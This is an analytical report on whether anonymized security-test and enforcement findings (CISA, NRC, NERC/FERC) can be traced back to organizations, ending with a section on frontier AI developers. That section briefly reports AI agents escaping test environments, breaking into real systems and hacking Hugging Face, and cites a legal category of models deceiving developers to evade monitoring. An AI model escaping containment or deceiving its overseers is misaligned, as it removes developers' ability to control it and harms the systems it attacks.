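The main argument for anonymity in a voluntary program is that naming organizations would drive them away. CISA has more requests than it can handle, so it could lose many volunteers and still conduct as many tests. But the organizations that remained would probably be the most confident ones, so CISA would test fewer of the weak networks it can help most.

Naming organizations would also make the tests less useful. Organizations help choose the scope and targets, so one that expected publicity could leave out its oldest systems and offer its best-protected ones. The public would then see a reassuring result under the organization's name but learn little about how secure it was.

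Candor matters most for explaining why something went wrong. CISA's team could find an outdated web server without anyone's help, but it would have had trouble learning that managers had dismissed their staff's warnings about it. If the report had named the organization, its leaders might not have agreed to publish that, and its staff might not have told CISA.

The best-known example of people reporting more freely when names are removed comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

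The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System. People give their names so that NASA can call them with questions. NASA removes the names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its public database. The program has received well over a million reports, and in recent years around 100,000 a year.

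NASA's aviation safety reporting program is good evidence that an anonymized system can keep people reporting for decades, but anonymity isn't the only incentive. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. Some pilots may file reports mainly for that protection, and we can't tell from the number of reports how many would still file without it.

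NASA also depends on candor more than CISA does. If two aircraft nearly collide because a pilot misheard an instruction, the pilot may be the only person who knows why. CISA's red team finds weaknesses itself, so it needs permission to enter the network more than it needs people to admit mistakes.

When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes a report that names the airline and the flight. The board doesn't need the airline to volunteer, because it has the wreckage, the flight recorders and the power to issue subpoenas. Aviation has had both anonymous reports of near misses and named reports on accidents for half a century, so naming organizations in compulsory investigations need not stop people from volunteering information elsewhere.

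NRC's exercises are closer to accident investigations because plants can't refuse them, so NRC could name those that fail without losing participants. Plants might still be somewhat less candid, but NRC has publicly defended secrecy mainly by arguing that disclosure could guide attackers to weak plants.

That danger could be serious. Suppose three of 54 plants couldn't stop an attack. Terrorists choosing a plant at random would pick one of the three about 6% of the time, but with a list of the three they would do so every time. A failed exercise might still help attackers after the plant had fixed the specific problem, because it could also indicate poor training or management.

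But the list would be much less useful to attackers if the plant had really improved before NRC published the result. They would also have to consider that a plant that had just failed publicly might now be the most alert in the country. The risk therefore depends on how thorough the repairs are, and NRC could wait to publish until its inspectors had checked them.

NRC has also worried about other plants. Its 2005 guidance, which the staff quoted the following year, advised against publishing even corrected weaknesses because "a weakness corrected at one facility may not yet be discovered at another". This is a good reason to withhold how the attackers got in, but a much weaker one to withhold the plant's name. Neighbors who want assurance need the name and the result, not the attackers' route. The staff's 2008 proposal would have given them the site, the general area of the problem and its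 color, but only after the plant had corrected the problem or adequately compensated for it.

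## How an unnamed organization can be identified

Some readers can work out which organization a publication describes, although the arguments for leaving names out assume they can't. How anonymous a publication is for a reader depends on how many organizations fit everything that reader knows, including things the agency never published. These organizations are the reader's candidate set. A customer who reads about an unnamed water utility may have thousands of candidates, while a member of that utility's security staff has only one.

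### Counting the candidates

In *k-Anonymity* (2002), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described how she found the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. A state agency had removed the names from state employees' records before sharing them, but left in their ZIP codes, birth dates and sex. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. Six people on the list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

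Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, a rule that each record must share its identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. If *k* is 5, someone who knows all those details about a person will find either at least five records that could belong to that person or none.

The same counting works for organizations. Suppose a country has only eight utilities:

| Utility | Sector | Size | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
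| Alder | Water | Large | West |
| Birch | Water | Large | West |
| Cedar | Water | Large | South |
| Dogwood | Water | Small | West |
| Elm | Water | Small | South |
| Fir | Power | Large | West |
| Hawthorn | Power | Large | South |
| Juniper | Power | Small | West |

Suppose an agency could have tested any of five water utilities. If its report describes "a large water utility", readers can narrow the candidates to three, and adding "in the West" leaves only Alder and Birch. If the agency had tested Cedar, giving its size and region would have identified it, because Cedar is the only large water utility in the South.

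Under Sweeney's rule, *k* depends on the record with the least protection. If the agency publishes results for all eight utilities and gives only their sectors, *k* is 3, the number of power utilities. If it adds their sizes, *k* falls to 1, because Juniper is the only small power utility. An agency that gives the same details in every report will therefore protect some organizations much better than others. That would be a good reason for CISA to include a sector label in only some advisories, though it may not be CISA's actual reason.

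An advisory about a single case contains no other records that the organization could be confused with, so its anonymity depends on how many organizations in the world fit the description. CISA can only estimate that number because it doesn't know what every other network looks like.

### When all the candidates have the same problem

A large candidate set protects an organization only if the candidates' results differ. Suppose the agency tests all five water utilities in the table and reports that none noticed the attack. Readers then know that their own utility failed, even though they can't match individual results to utilities. Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues described this weakness of k-anonymity, the homogeneity problem, in *l-Diversity* (2006).

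Readers can learn something about each organization even when the results differ. If four of the five utilities failed, customers of any one of them can put the chance that their utility failed at 80%.

A good result reported for a whole group also reveals the result for each member, as when the NRC reported no ineffective exercises at any nuclear plant in 2024. The same inference can expose a weakness. CISA has said that its red team has never seen an organization use Microsoft's control for program log-ins. Anyone who learns that the team had tested a certain company before that remark can infer that the company wasn't using the control, even if CISA never wrote an advisory about it. An organization therefore has some reason to keep even the fact of a test secret.

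### Subtracting one report from another

Two reports that each conceal an organization's result can reveal it when combined. Suppose an agency reports that four utilities took 30 minutes on average to disconnect an infected machine. It then adds a fifth utility, Elm, and reports an average of 40 minutes for all five. The five utilities took 5 × 40 = 200 minutes in total and the original four took 4 × 30 = 120, so Elm took 80 minutes. To calculate this from the reports, a reader only needs to know that Elm joined and that the other four results stayed the same.

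An organization can also subtract its own results from a pooled figure. If a report averages the results of two organizations, each can calculate the other's exact figure, although it may not know which organization the other is.

Readers who know which firms joined or left a pool can try to work out those firms' results by subtracting one year's figures from the next. CISA's yearly RVA analyses are fairly safe from this, because recent editions pool more than a hundred assessments and the mix of organizations changes every year. The UK's financial regulators have a much smaller pool, so the risk would be greater if they published a comparison of the same firms over time.

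### What staff, suppliers and intruders know

An agency can estimate what the public knows, but not what every reader knows privately. The assessed organization's staff will recognize the events described. A software supplier knows which customers run its product, and a rival may have hired some of the organization's former employees.

Details that mean nothing to the public can identify an organization to someone who knows its network. For example, CISA's November 2024 advisory includes a count of 42 machines with a risky setting. Any ordinary user of a Windows network can normally look up how many of its machines have that setting, so a former contractor with old notes might recognize the number.

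CISA also wrote that its team used Shodan and Censys, two public search engines for internet-connected machines, before it found the vulnerable web server. Some of the many other people who use these tools may have found the same server. CISA made the organization harder to identify by not naming the web product. But whoever left the web shell on the server, whether a well-meaning tester or a criminal, would have a good chance of recognizing the case.

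Foreign intelligence services are the most worrying of these readers because they may already be inside the network. Even with the organization's name removed, they could compare the advisory with their own access to learn which weaknesses the organization now knows about and which of their entry points CISA seems to have missed.

### Weighing the candidates

Counting candidates treats them all as equally likely, but a reader may have good reasons to suspect one more than the others. The probability that a report describes a particular candidate is proportional to two things multiplied together: how likely the reader thought that candidate was beforehand, and how well the candidate fits the new details. For candidate *i* and detail *d*:

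P(*i* | *d*) = P(*i*) × P(*d* | *i*) / Σ P(*j*) × P(*d* | *j*)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates and makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose an agency reports on "a large water utility", which could be Alder, Birch or Cedar. Alder's director has publicly praised the agency's tests, so a reader thinks Alder is twice as likely as either of the others to have asked for one. The report also mentions that the utility recently joined two networks. The reader knows that Alder bought a smaller neighbor last year, and estimates that a report on Alder would include such a detail 80% of the time, and a report on each of the others 20% of the time.

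| Candidate | Probability before | Fit with the detail | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50% | 80% | 0.40 | 80% |
| Birch | 25% | 20% | 0.05 | 10% |
| Cedar | 25% | 20% | 0.05 | 10% |

All three utilities still fit the report, but Alder has lost most of its anonymity. If Birch then publicly denies being the subject, and the reader believes it, the probability that the subject is Alder rises to 89%. If Cedar denies it too, only Alder is left.

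The reader could also identify the wrong organization, because the percentages for fit are guesses and the agency may have blurred or changed some of the details. Even if the guesses are good, a newspaper that named every organization it was 80% sure of would accuse the wrong one about one time in five. Anonymized publication can therefore harm organizations that the agency never tested.

### How CISA's advisories hold up

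CISA's sector label for Organization B, the utility in "A Tale of Two SOCs", fits tens of thousands of American water utilities. Organization B is probably one of the larger ones, because a utility with two IT employees is unlikely to have a security team that disconnects infected machines within minutes. That still leaves an outsider with many candidates. Organization A's label, government services and facilities, covers a huge range of public bodies.

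Readers' prior knowledge probably does more to identify the organization than anything in the text. CISA tests only some of the organizations that ask, so a reader who knew which ones could rule out almost every utility in the country. CISA doesn't publish a list, but a publicly owned utility might mention the test in its board minutes, and a company might mention it to reassure a large customer.

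CISA's publication delays make an organization slightly harder to identify. When an advisory comes out more than a year after the test, the organization may have replaced the software that the advisory describes, so a search of its current machines will turn up less. People who were there during the test can still recognize the organization.

There is no well-known case of anyone publicly identifying an organization from one of CISA's red-team advisories. This is only weak evidence that the anonymity works, because a rival or intelligence service that identified an organization would have no reason to announce it. Journalists have had little reason to try, because an organization that volunteers for a test and does badly hasn't broken any rules.

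### Power companies under a false blank

Journalists had better reasons to identify power companies that had broken cybersecurity rules than to identify organizations that volunteer for red-team tests. The power companies' cases come from enforcement records. The cases didn't involve test break-ins to the companies' networks, and the companies couldn't opt out of enforcement.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces reliability standards for the electric grid. The power industry funds NERC, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees it. NERC's cybersecurity standards include rules on background checks, software patches and staff training. When NERC finds a violation through an audit or the company's own report, it usually settles with the company and files a notice of penalty with FERC.

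NERC filed its first notices under the cybersecurity standards in July 2010, calling each violator an "unidentified registered entity", and kept using that label for years. The *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019), by FERC and NERC staff, mentions only one exception, a federal power agency whose identity mattered because the agency disputed FERC's authority to fine a federal body.

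The public notices were otherwise detailed. NERC typically described the violation, the weakness it had created and the repairs. Readers could often also learn the region and the size of the penalty.

Outsiders also had a list of candidates, because NERC publishes a registry of the organizations it regulates. Michael Mabee, a grid-security campaigner who sued FERC for the names, attached a copy to his *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025). The copy listed 1,744 organizations and their functions. NERC works through six regional bodies, so knowing an organization's region would narrow the list to roughly 290 on average. Knowing that it received a large penalty for violations at several sites would narrow the list much further.

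### PG&E and Duke Energy

In a February notice, NERC (2018) described a company whose contractor had left some of its data on the internet without a password. The data included more than 30,000 records of the company's equipment, with server names and network addresses. Records related to critical equipment stayed online for 70 days. A "white hat" hacker, one who looks for flaws to report them, had warned the company.

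The hacker already knew whose data it was, and so could identify the organization in NERC's notice. NERC also wrote that the contractor's logs showed visits from unknown addresses, so other people may have been able to identify it too, including some who meant harm.

Mabee asked FERC for the company's name in April 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. According to Mabee's *FOIA Lawsuit and CIP Violation Database*, FERC refused in May and released the name in August, after an appeal. The company was Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and its penalty was $2.7 million. FERC's staff wrote that nobody had used the act to request such a name before 2018, which helps explain why the label had lasted eight years.

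NERC filed a much larger case on January 25, 2019. An unnamed company had agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations, which NERC described in a 765-page filing. A week later, Sobczak and Behr (2019) identified the company as Duke Energy in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*, based on several industry sources. The trade site Utility Dive noted that The Wall Street Journal had also confirmed the name. Duke declined to comment, and NERC still refused to name the company.

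The notice contained strong hints. NERC referred to "the Companies" in the plural and blamed poor communication between different parts of the organization, which suggested a parent company with several utilities. Few such companies are large enough for a fine of that size. But the reporters credited their sources, so they may not have needed to deduce the name from these hints.

NERC wanted to keep Duke's name secret because the company might find more gaps while it overhauled its security. Sobczak and Behr explained that their publication, E&E News, named Duke because sources said it had improved its security in recent years. A reporter's sources can't easily judge whether a company has fixed 127 violations, but NERC had no way to stop publication.

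*Major utilities sanctioned for cybersecurity violations* (2019), by the law firm Willkie, lists a third large company, DTE Energy, which had agreed to pay $1.7 million in 2016. Willkie described these disclosures as unusual, and they were a tiny share of the total. But they included the two largest penalties NERC had ever imposed for security violations, Duke's and the previous record, PG&E's. Companies mostly stayed anonymous in small cases that few people cared about.

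CISA's advisories give people less reason to leak a name because they involve no fines. Information requests to CISA are also less likely to succeed if the organization has used the federal program that protects information that companies volunteer. However, an advisory about a company that is very large or has just suffered a serious attack could attract the same kind of attention as Duke's fine.

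### A request for about 1,500 names

Between December 2018 and August 2019, Mabee asked FERC for the names in 253 more cases. Some notices covered many companies, so he was asking for about 1,500 names, including repeat violators. He sued in November 2019, and the court ordered FERC to work through 10 to 15 cases a month. By the end of January 2022, FERC had released 141 names (about 9%) and refused 1,349.

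FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) lists what its staff considered in each case: how much the public notice already revealed, whether the company had since fixed the problem and passed an audit, whether the violation was technical or administrative, how long ago it had happened, and whether the company's name would help someone who wanted to cause harm.

FERC mostly released names in old and minor cases. Many of the cases in Mabee (2022), *COVERUP UPDATE*, date from 2010 to 2012 and involved no fine. The releases are a poor test of whether naming is dangerous, because FERC had already held back the names it thought would help attackers. A lack of attacks on the 141 would be weak evidence that naming the other 1,349 is safe.

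Mabee argued that FERC's choices were inconsistent. He cited two notices from the same day in July 2010 about violations of the same standard on staff training and access. Both companies had fixed their problems before NERC filed the notices. FERC named one company, Duke Energy again, in 2019 but refused to name the other in 2021. The violations differed in their details, so this doesn't prove that FERC was arbitrary, but it is hard to see why releasing the second name was still dangerous after more than ten years.

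The main question in the lawsuit is how much a name adds to details that are already public. FERC argued that the names were dangerous when combined with NERC's notices, and that giving them to Mabee would effectively give them to everyone. Mabee replied that attackers would find NERC's public registry more useful. This argument is weak because the registry shows which companies exist but not which ones had poor security. His stronger argument is that the companies fixed all of these violations more than five years ago, and most more than ten years ago.

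How quickly an old violation loses its value to an attacker depends on the type of violation. An attacker can do little with the news that a company once kept poor training records, but signs of careless management, such as a failed exercise at a nuclear plant, could remain useful for longer.

Mabee also argued that customers need the names to hold their utilities to account. He wrote that in several cases utilities had asked to recover their penalties from customers, who didn't know what they were paying for.

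### The plan to publish names, and its reversal

In August 2019, the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed reversing which information was public and which was confidential. In future cases, NERC would publish the company's name, the standard it had violated and the penalty, while the details of the violation, the weakness and the repairs would be confidential. NERC would also file the notice only after the company had fixed the problem.

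One reason the staffs gave for the change was that, under the existing format, employees or contractors could disclose a company's name, or readers could work it out from "seemingly insignificant details". Anyone who learned the name could then combine it with NERC's public description of the company's weaknesses. If NERC instead published the name and kept the description secret, knowing the name would not reveal the weaknesses.

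They acknowledged that hackers might respond to a name by scanning the company's systems or sending its staff phishing emails. But they thought a name, a standard and a penalty would not be enough to guide a focused attack.

In its single-case advisories, CISA publishes the details and withholds the organization's name, which is the format that the two staffs wanted to abandon. Defenders need the details, but if someone leaks the name, readers will immediately have a full account of how CISA broke into that organization, and the same methods may still work.

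More openness would have hurt defenders in NERC's case too. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Staff Proposes Risky Plan to Identify Utilities with Cybersecurity Violations* (2019) argued that utilities used the unnamed notices to learn how NERC interpreted its standards and what mistakes other companies commonly made. The law firm saw no benefit in the proposal beyond a "name and shame" approach. That understates what customers and legislators would have gained, but other utilities would have lost useful information. The staffs promised to keep sharing lessons with the industry but did not say how.

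FERC received 77 sets of comments, and utilities and their trade groups raised concerns. In September 2020, the two staffs dropped the plan in a second white paper. NERC would instead ask FERC to keep entire filings on cybersecurity violations confidential, and would stop publishing redacted versions. Utility Dive quoted Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen calling this "a complete 180". The year before, Public Citizen had urged FERC in *FERC Should Require Naming the Utility Facing a Record Penalty* to make NERC confirm which utility had agreed to the $10 million fine.

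The new policy makes it very hard to deduce which company was penalized, because outsiders have almost no information to work from. It also removes the public descriptions that other utilities had learned from. Mabee wrote that NERC had stopped giving the public any data on these penalties in August 2020. NERC still publishes pooled figures, however. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that five of the cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025.

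NERC can't take back the detailed notices it published before the reversal, so if another company's name comes out, readers will be able to look up what that company did wrong. As of January 2025, more than five years after Mabee sued, the court had not decided whether FERC must release the remaining names.

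## Whether frontier AI developers can stay anonymous

NERC's registry listed 1,744 organizations, and reporters still identified the one that had agreed to the largest fine. Far fewer companies train the most capable AI models. If a government announced that an unnamed frontier AI developer had failed a red-team assessment, many people who follow the industry could list the candidates from memory.

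### How many companies count

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's frontier AI law, usually called SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

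Few models were above that line while the state legislature was considering the bill. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate that two publicly available models exceeded it in April 2025, so probably no more than two companies had released one. About 30 models exceeded 10^25 calculations, the European Union's line for imposing extra duties. The paper forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed the higher line by the end of 2028, with a median of 81.

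Those are counts of models, and one company can train many. The number of developers above a fixed threshold will probably grow too, but a company that crosses it in 2028 may be years behind the leaders. A government worried about the theft of the most dangerous models would have little reason to start with that company.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the number of companies capable of frontier training runs at "only a few". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that agreed to share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. CalMatters, a California news site, reports that a Stanford group that tracks transparency in AI studied 13 companies. A reader trying to identify the frontier developer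 in an anonymized security test would therefore have between four and 13 realistic candidates, and probably closer to four.

California may make it easier to list the companies that an anonymized finding could be about. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies the law should cover as a question the state still has to settle. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and one of its aims must be to make them verifiable by outsiders. Verifiable definitions are sensible for enforcement, but they would also give readers an official way to draw up the list. Readers would still miss any company that had started a large training run without announcing it, which gives the listed companies a little cover.

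### What sets the developers apart

Frontier developers differ from one another in publicly known ways, unlike the thousands of water utilities that use the same software from the same suppliers. Google designs its own AI chips and runs a cloud business. Anthropic has trained its models on Amazon's and Google's chips, and OpenAI relied for years on Microsoft's data centers. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so a report about the theft of secret weights would suggest a different developer, at least where those models are concerned. Google and Meta also employ many times more people than OpenAI or Anthropic.

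CISA's advisories routinely contain this kind of detail. In the August 2026 advisory, CISA disclosed that Organization A used Amazon's cloud, which did little to identify it. The same fact about a frontier developer could rule out half the candidates. Even a range for the number of security staff, which would be harmless for a utility, might fit only one developer.

The timing of a test could also reveal which developer was tested. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that frontier AI companies do frontier training runs only once or twice a year. If an advisory mentioned that the red team arrived just as a large run was ending, readers could compare that with each company's model release dates.

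SB 53 could also help readers identify a developer. It requires every large frontier developer to publish, under its own name, a document that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights. The developer may redact details to protect its security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. A reader who found an unusual safeguard in an anonymized advisory could search these documents for a developer that claims to use it.

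Some past incidents are also public. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) describes two incidents from July 2026. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real systems during a security test, after a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left them connected to the internet. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment by finding a previously unknown flaw. If an advisory praised an unnamed developer for tightening its test environments after such an accident, most readers would think of Anthropic and OpenAI first.

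### Testing the company and testing its models

No government appears to have published red-team findings on a frontier AI developer's own security, whether or not it named the developer. CISA or another agency may have tested a developer's computer networks and kept the test secret, so the lack of a publication is weak evidence that nobody has tested them.

Governments have published a good deal about the companies' models, which is easy to confuse with findings about the companies' own security. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given American and British government researchers access to models, training data and classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The researchers tested how well the models resisted misuse. Such tests don't measure a company's network security, since a model could refuse every dangerous request while its weights sat on a badly protected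 server.

An escape from a test environment is harder to classify. OpenAI's agent got out through a flaw in software the company relied on to contain it, so the incident revealed something about the company's defenses as well as the model. But OpenAI was itself running the agent inside the company, whereas a foreign intruder would first have to get in.

The closest thing to an anonymized government finding on developers' security came from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies. In 2024 it concluded that some top AI labs had very poor protection against espionage, but it didn't specify how many. Gladstone based this finding on conversations rather than an attempted break-in. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the firm had met with insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. Readers therefore knew most of the labs Gladstone might have meant, but couldn't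 tell which ones deserved the criticism.

Private testers have been less discreet. In September 2026, a small Indian security firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI, and CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) named both companies. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting program, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Readers of the news coverage can now compare it with a future advisory. The coverage is no substitute for the results of a red team assessment, though, because a bug-hunting program does not measure how well the company's defenders respond.

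### One failure among five

Suppose the government tests five developers and reports that one of them lost control of its model weights. These invented companies differ in a few well-known ways:

| Developer | Chips | Data centers | Earlier break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocet | Own design | Owned | None known |
| Bittern | Bought | Rented | Reported last year |
| Curlew | Bought | Rented | None known |
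| Dunlin | Bought | Owned | None known |
| Egret | Bought | Owned | None known |

An outsider who knows nothing else has a 1 in 5 chance of guessing the right developer. Dunlin, which knows that it passed, has a 1 in 4 chance. If Dunlin and Egret both passed and tell each other so, each has a 1 in 3 chance.

A single technical detail can reveal more than either of these. If the report mentions that the red team used a flaw in the company's own chip-management software, many readers will conclude that it describes Avocet. If it mentions a rented data center, the company must be Bittern or Curlew. Each of those two knows its own result, so the one that passed will know for certain that the report describes the other.

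A cloud company that rents data centers to both may also know which developer was tested, because it could have seen the red team's activity in its own logs. Cloud companies can also invest in AI developers or compete with them, so the company might have strong commercial reasons to care which developer it was.

A foreign intelligence service may not need to know which AI developer a finding describes. If it is well funded, it can try all five, and may already be doing so. An attacker choosing among tens of thousands of water utilities, by contrast, gains a lot from a list of weak ones. The developer's name would still help the service decide where to put its best people, but a description of the method could help it much more. Removing the name therefore gives AI developers less protection against the most dangerous attackers than it gives water utilities.

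### When most of them fail

Anonymity weakens for every developer as the number of failures rises. If *f* of *n* developers failed, an outsider can estimate the chance that any particular one failed as *f*/*n*. A developer that passed can exclude itself, so its estimate for each rival is *f*/(*n* − 1). A developer that failed can exclude both itself and its own failure, so its estimate for each rival is (*f* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

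| Failures among five | Chance for each developer, to an outsider | Chance for each rival, to a developer that passed | Chance for each rival, to a developer that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | Not applicable | 100% |

If the government reports that four of the five developers failed, the one that passed knows every rival's result. If it reports that all five failed, everyone knows every result, and omitting the names protects no one, which is the homogeneity problem again. Identical results would not be surprising, because the five companies hire from the same small group of specialists and face the same attackers.

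Repeating the tests lets readers subtract one total from another. Suppose that in the first year the government tests four of the five developers, leaving out Egret, and reports three failures. The next year it tests all five and reports four failures. If the original four had the same results as before, Egret must have failed.

Their results might have changed, but not in many ways that would save Egret. It can have passed only if all four of the others failed in the second year, which means that the one developer that had passed must have got worse while none of the other three improved. Suppose each of the four has a 90% chance of repeating its earlier result, independently of the others, and a reader starts with even odds on Egret:

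- The chance that exactly three of the original four fail again is 0.9^4 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.1 × 0.9^2, or about 68%. In that case Egret failed.
- The chance that all four fail is 0.1 × 0.9^3, or about 7%. In that case Egret passed.

The reader's estimate of the probability that Egret failed rises from 50% to about 90% (0.68 / 0.75). The government has published only two totals, and it cannot prevent this calculation by waiting, because both totals remain public.

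### Suspicion of companies that passed

Anonymity also harms the companies that did well. Suppose that Curlew was the only one of the five developers to fail. Customers who have no other information will suspect each developer equally, so 80% of the suspicion will fall on the four that passed. A hospital that refuses to buy from any company with a 1 in 5 chance of having failed will be unable to buy from any of them. By contrast, a single unnamed failure among tens of thousands of water utilities casts almost no doubt on any utility that passed.

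People may also suspect some developers more than others. Bittern passed, but people remember its break-in last year. If they think Bittern is three times as likely to have failed as each of the others, they will put its chance at 3/7, or 43%, and Curlew's at only 14%, so Bittern's earlier bad publicity reduces the suspicion of Curlew.

Bittern can say publicly that it passed. If people believe it, the chance that each of the remaining four is the company that failed rises to 25%, which gives the others more reason to make the same announcement. After two more announcements, the chance is 50% for each of the last two. If the last company that passed then says so, people can identify Curlew even though no one has named it. Economists call this process unraveling, and it works best when there are few companies and all of them have something to lose.

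Curlew could lie, but SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It is unclear whether the prohibition would cover a false claim about a network test. Curlew could also say that it never comments on security, which would be more convincing if it had followed that policy before the test.

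The government could forbid all five to discuss their results. That would protect Curlew but leave its competitors unable to defend themselves. In a voluntary program, companies with good security might then decline to take part, because they would gain little from a result they could not mention and would share the blame for another company's failure.

### The leaked ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

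In December 2026, confidential judgments about two developers became public with the companies' names attached. The Financial Times reported on December 4 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale, too low to keep out government hackers from a country such as China. The newspaper's sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

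Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

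These were not government red-team tests. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. If so, RAND could not have watched how Anthropic's defenders respond to an intruder. Such a rating has to be based on what outsiders can find out, and a company's security could be better or worse than its public documents suggest. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times story, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

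Anthropic objects to the method more than the conclusion. The company had written in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. This admission is better evidence than the leaked rating, because Anthropic knows its own network and had little to gain by understating its security.

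Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer meets this higher bar. The statement names no competitor but applies to all of them, like the report of five failures in the example. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's rivals than about Anthropic, which presumably knows much less about their networks than about its own. But if the statement is right, a government team that could truly imitate a leading state's hackers would probably break into every developer's network, and an anonymized report on those tests would not hide any developer's result.

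The weaknesses may also take a long time to fix. Rosen said that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit employees' access, and that these measures could slow their work on new models. A utility can change an unsafe certificate setting before CISA publishes its advisory, but a developer that needs years to get from SL3 to SL5 will still be vulnerable when a report comes out, even if the government waits a year to publish it.

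The names spread quickly. By December 6, the Israeli news site ynet had reported in Hebrew, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), that both companies were at the third level or slightly below. It described the reviews as assessments carried out at OpenAI and Anthropic but did not mention Anthropic's point about access, so readers could easily have assumed that inspectors had been inside the companies' buildings. When a confidential rating leaks, it can lose the qualifications its authors would have published with it.

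These accounts do not show whether RAND has also rated other developers. If it has, their results are still secret, but the leak makes their anonymity harder to preserve. If a later report combined the results for four companies, for example, readers could subtract the two ratings already public.

### California's anonymized incident report

The first official report to anonymize information about this small group of companies is due on January 1, 2027. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that it has reviewed. The report covers incidents rather than tests, but it raises the same problem of hiding a company among very few others.

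Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office runs a confidential online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where the public can report incidents too. The office must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

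The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

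A "catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fall in share value does not count as damage.

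The theft that security experts fear most would therefore usually not be reportable. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California. A successful government red team assessment would not be reportable either, because the company had authorized it. The report could be complete and accurate without containing anything about whether developers can protect their weights.

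Many other incidents also fall outside the law's definition. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state said the case did not meet the law's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of cases in which AI systems misbehaved, finds that nearly all of its incidents appear to fall outside the definition, though it does not decide whether the law covers any individual case.

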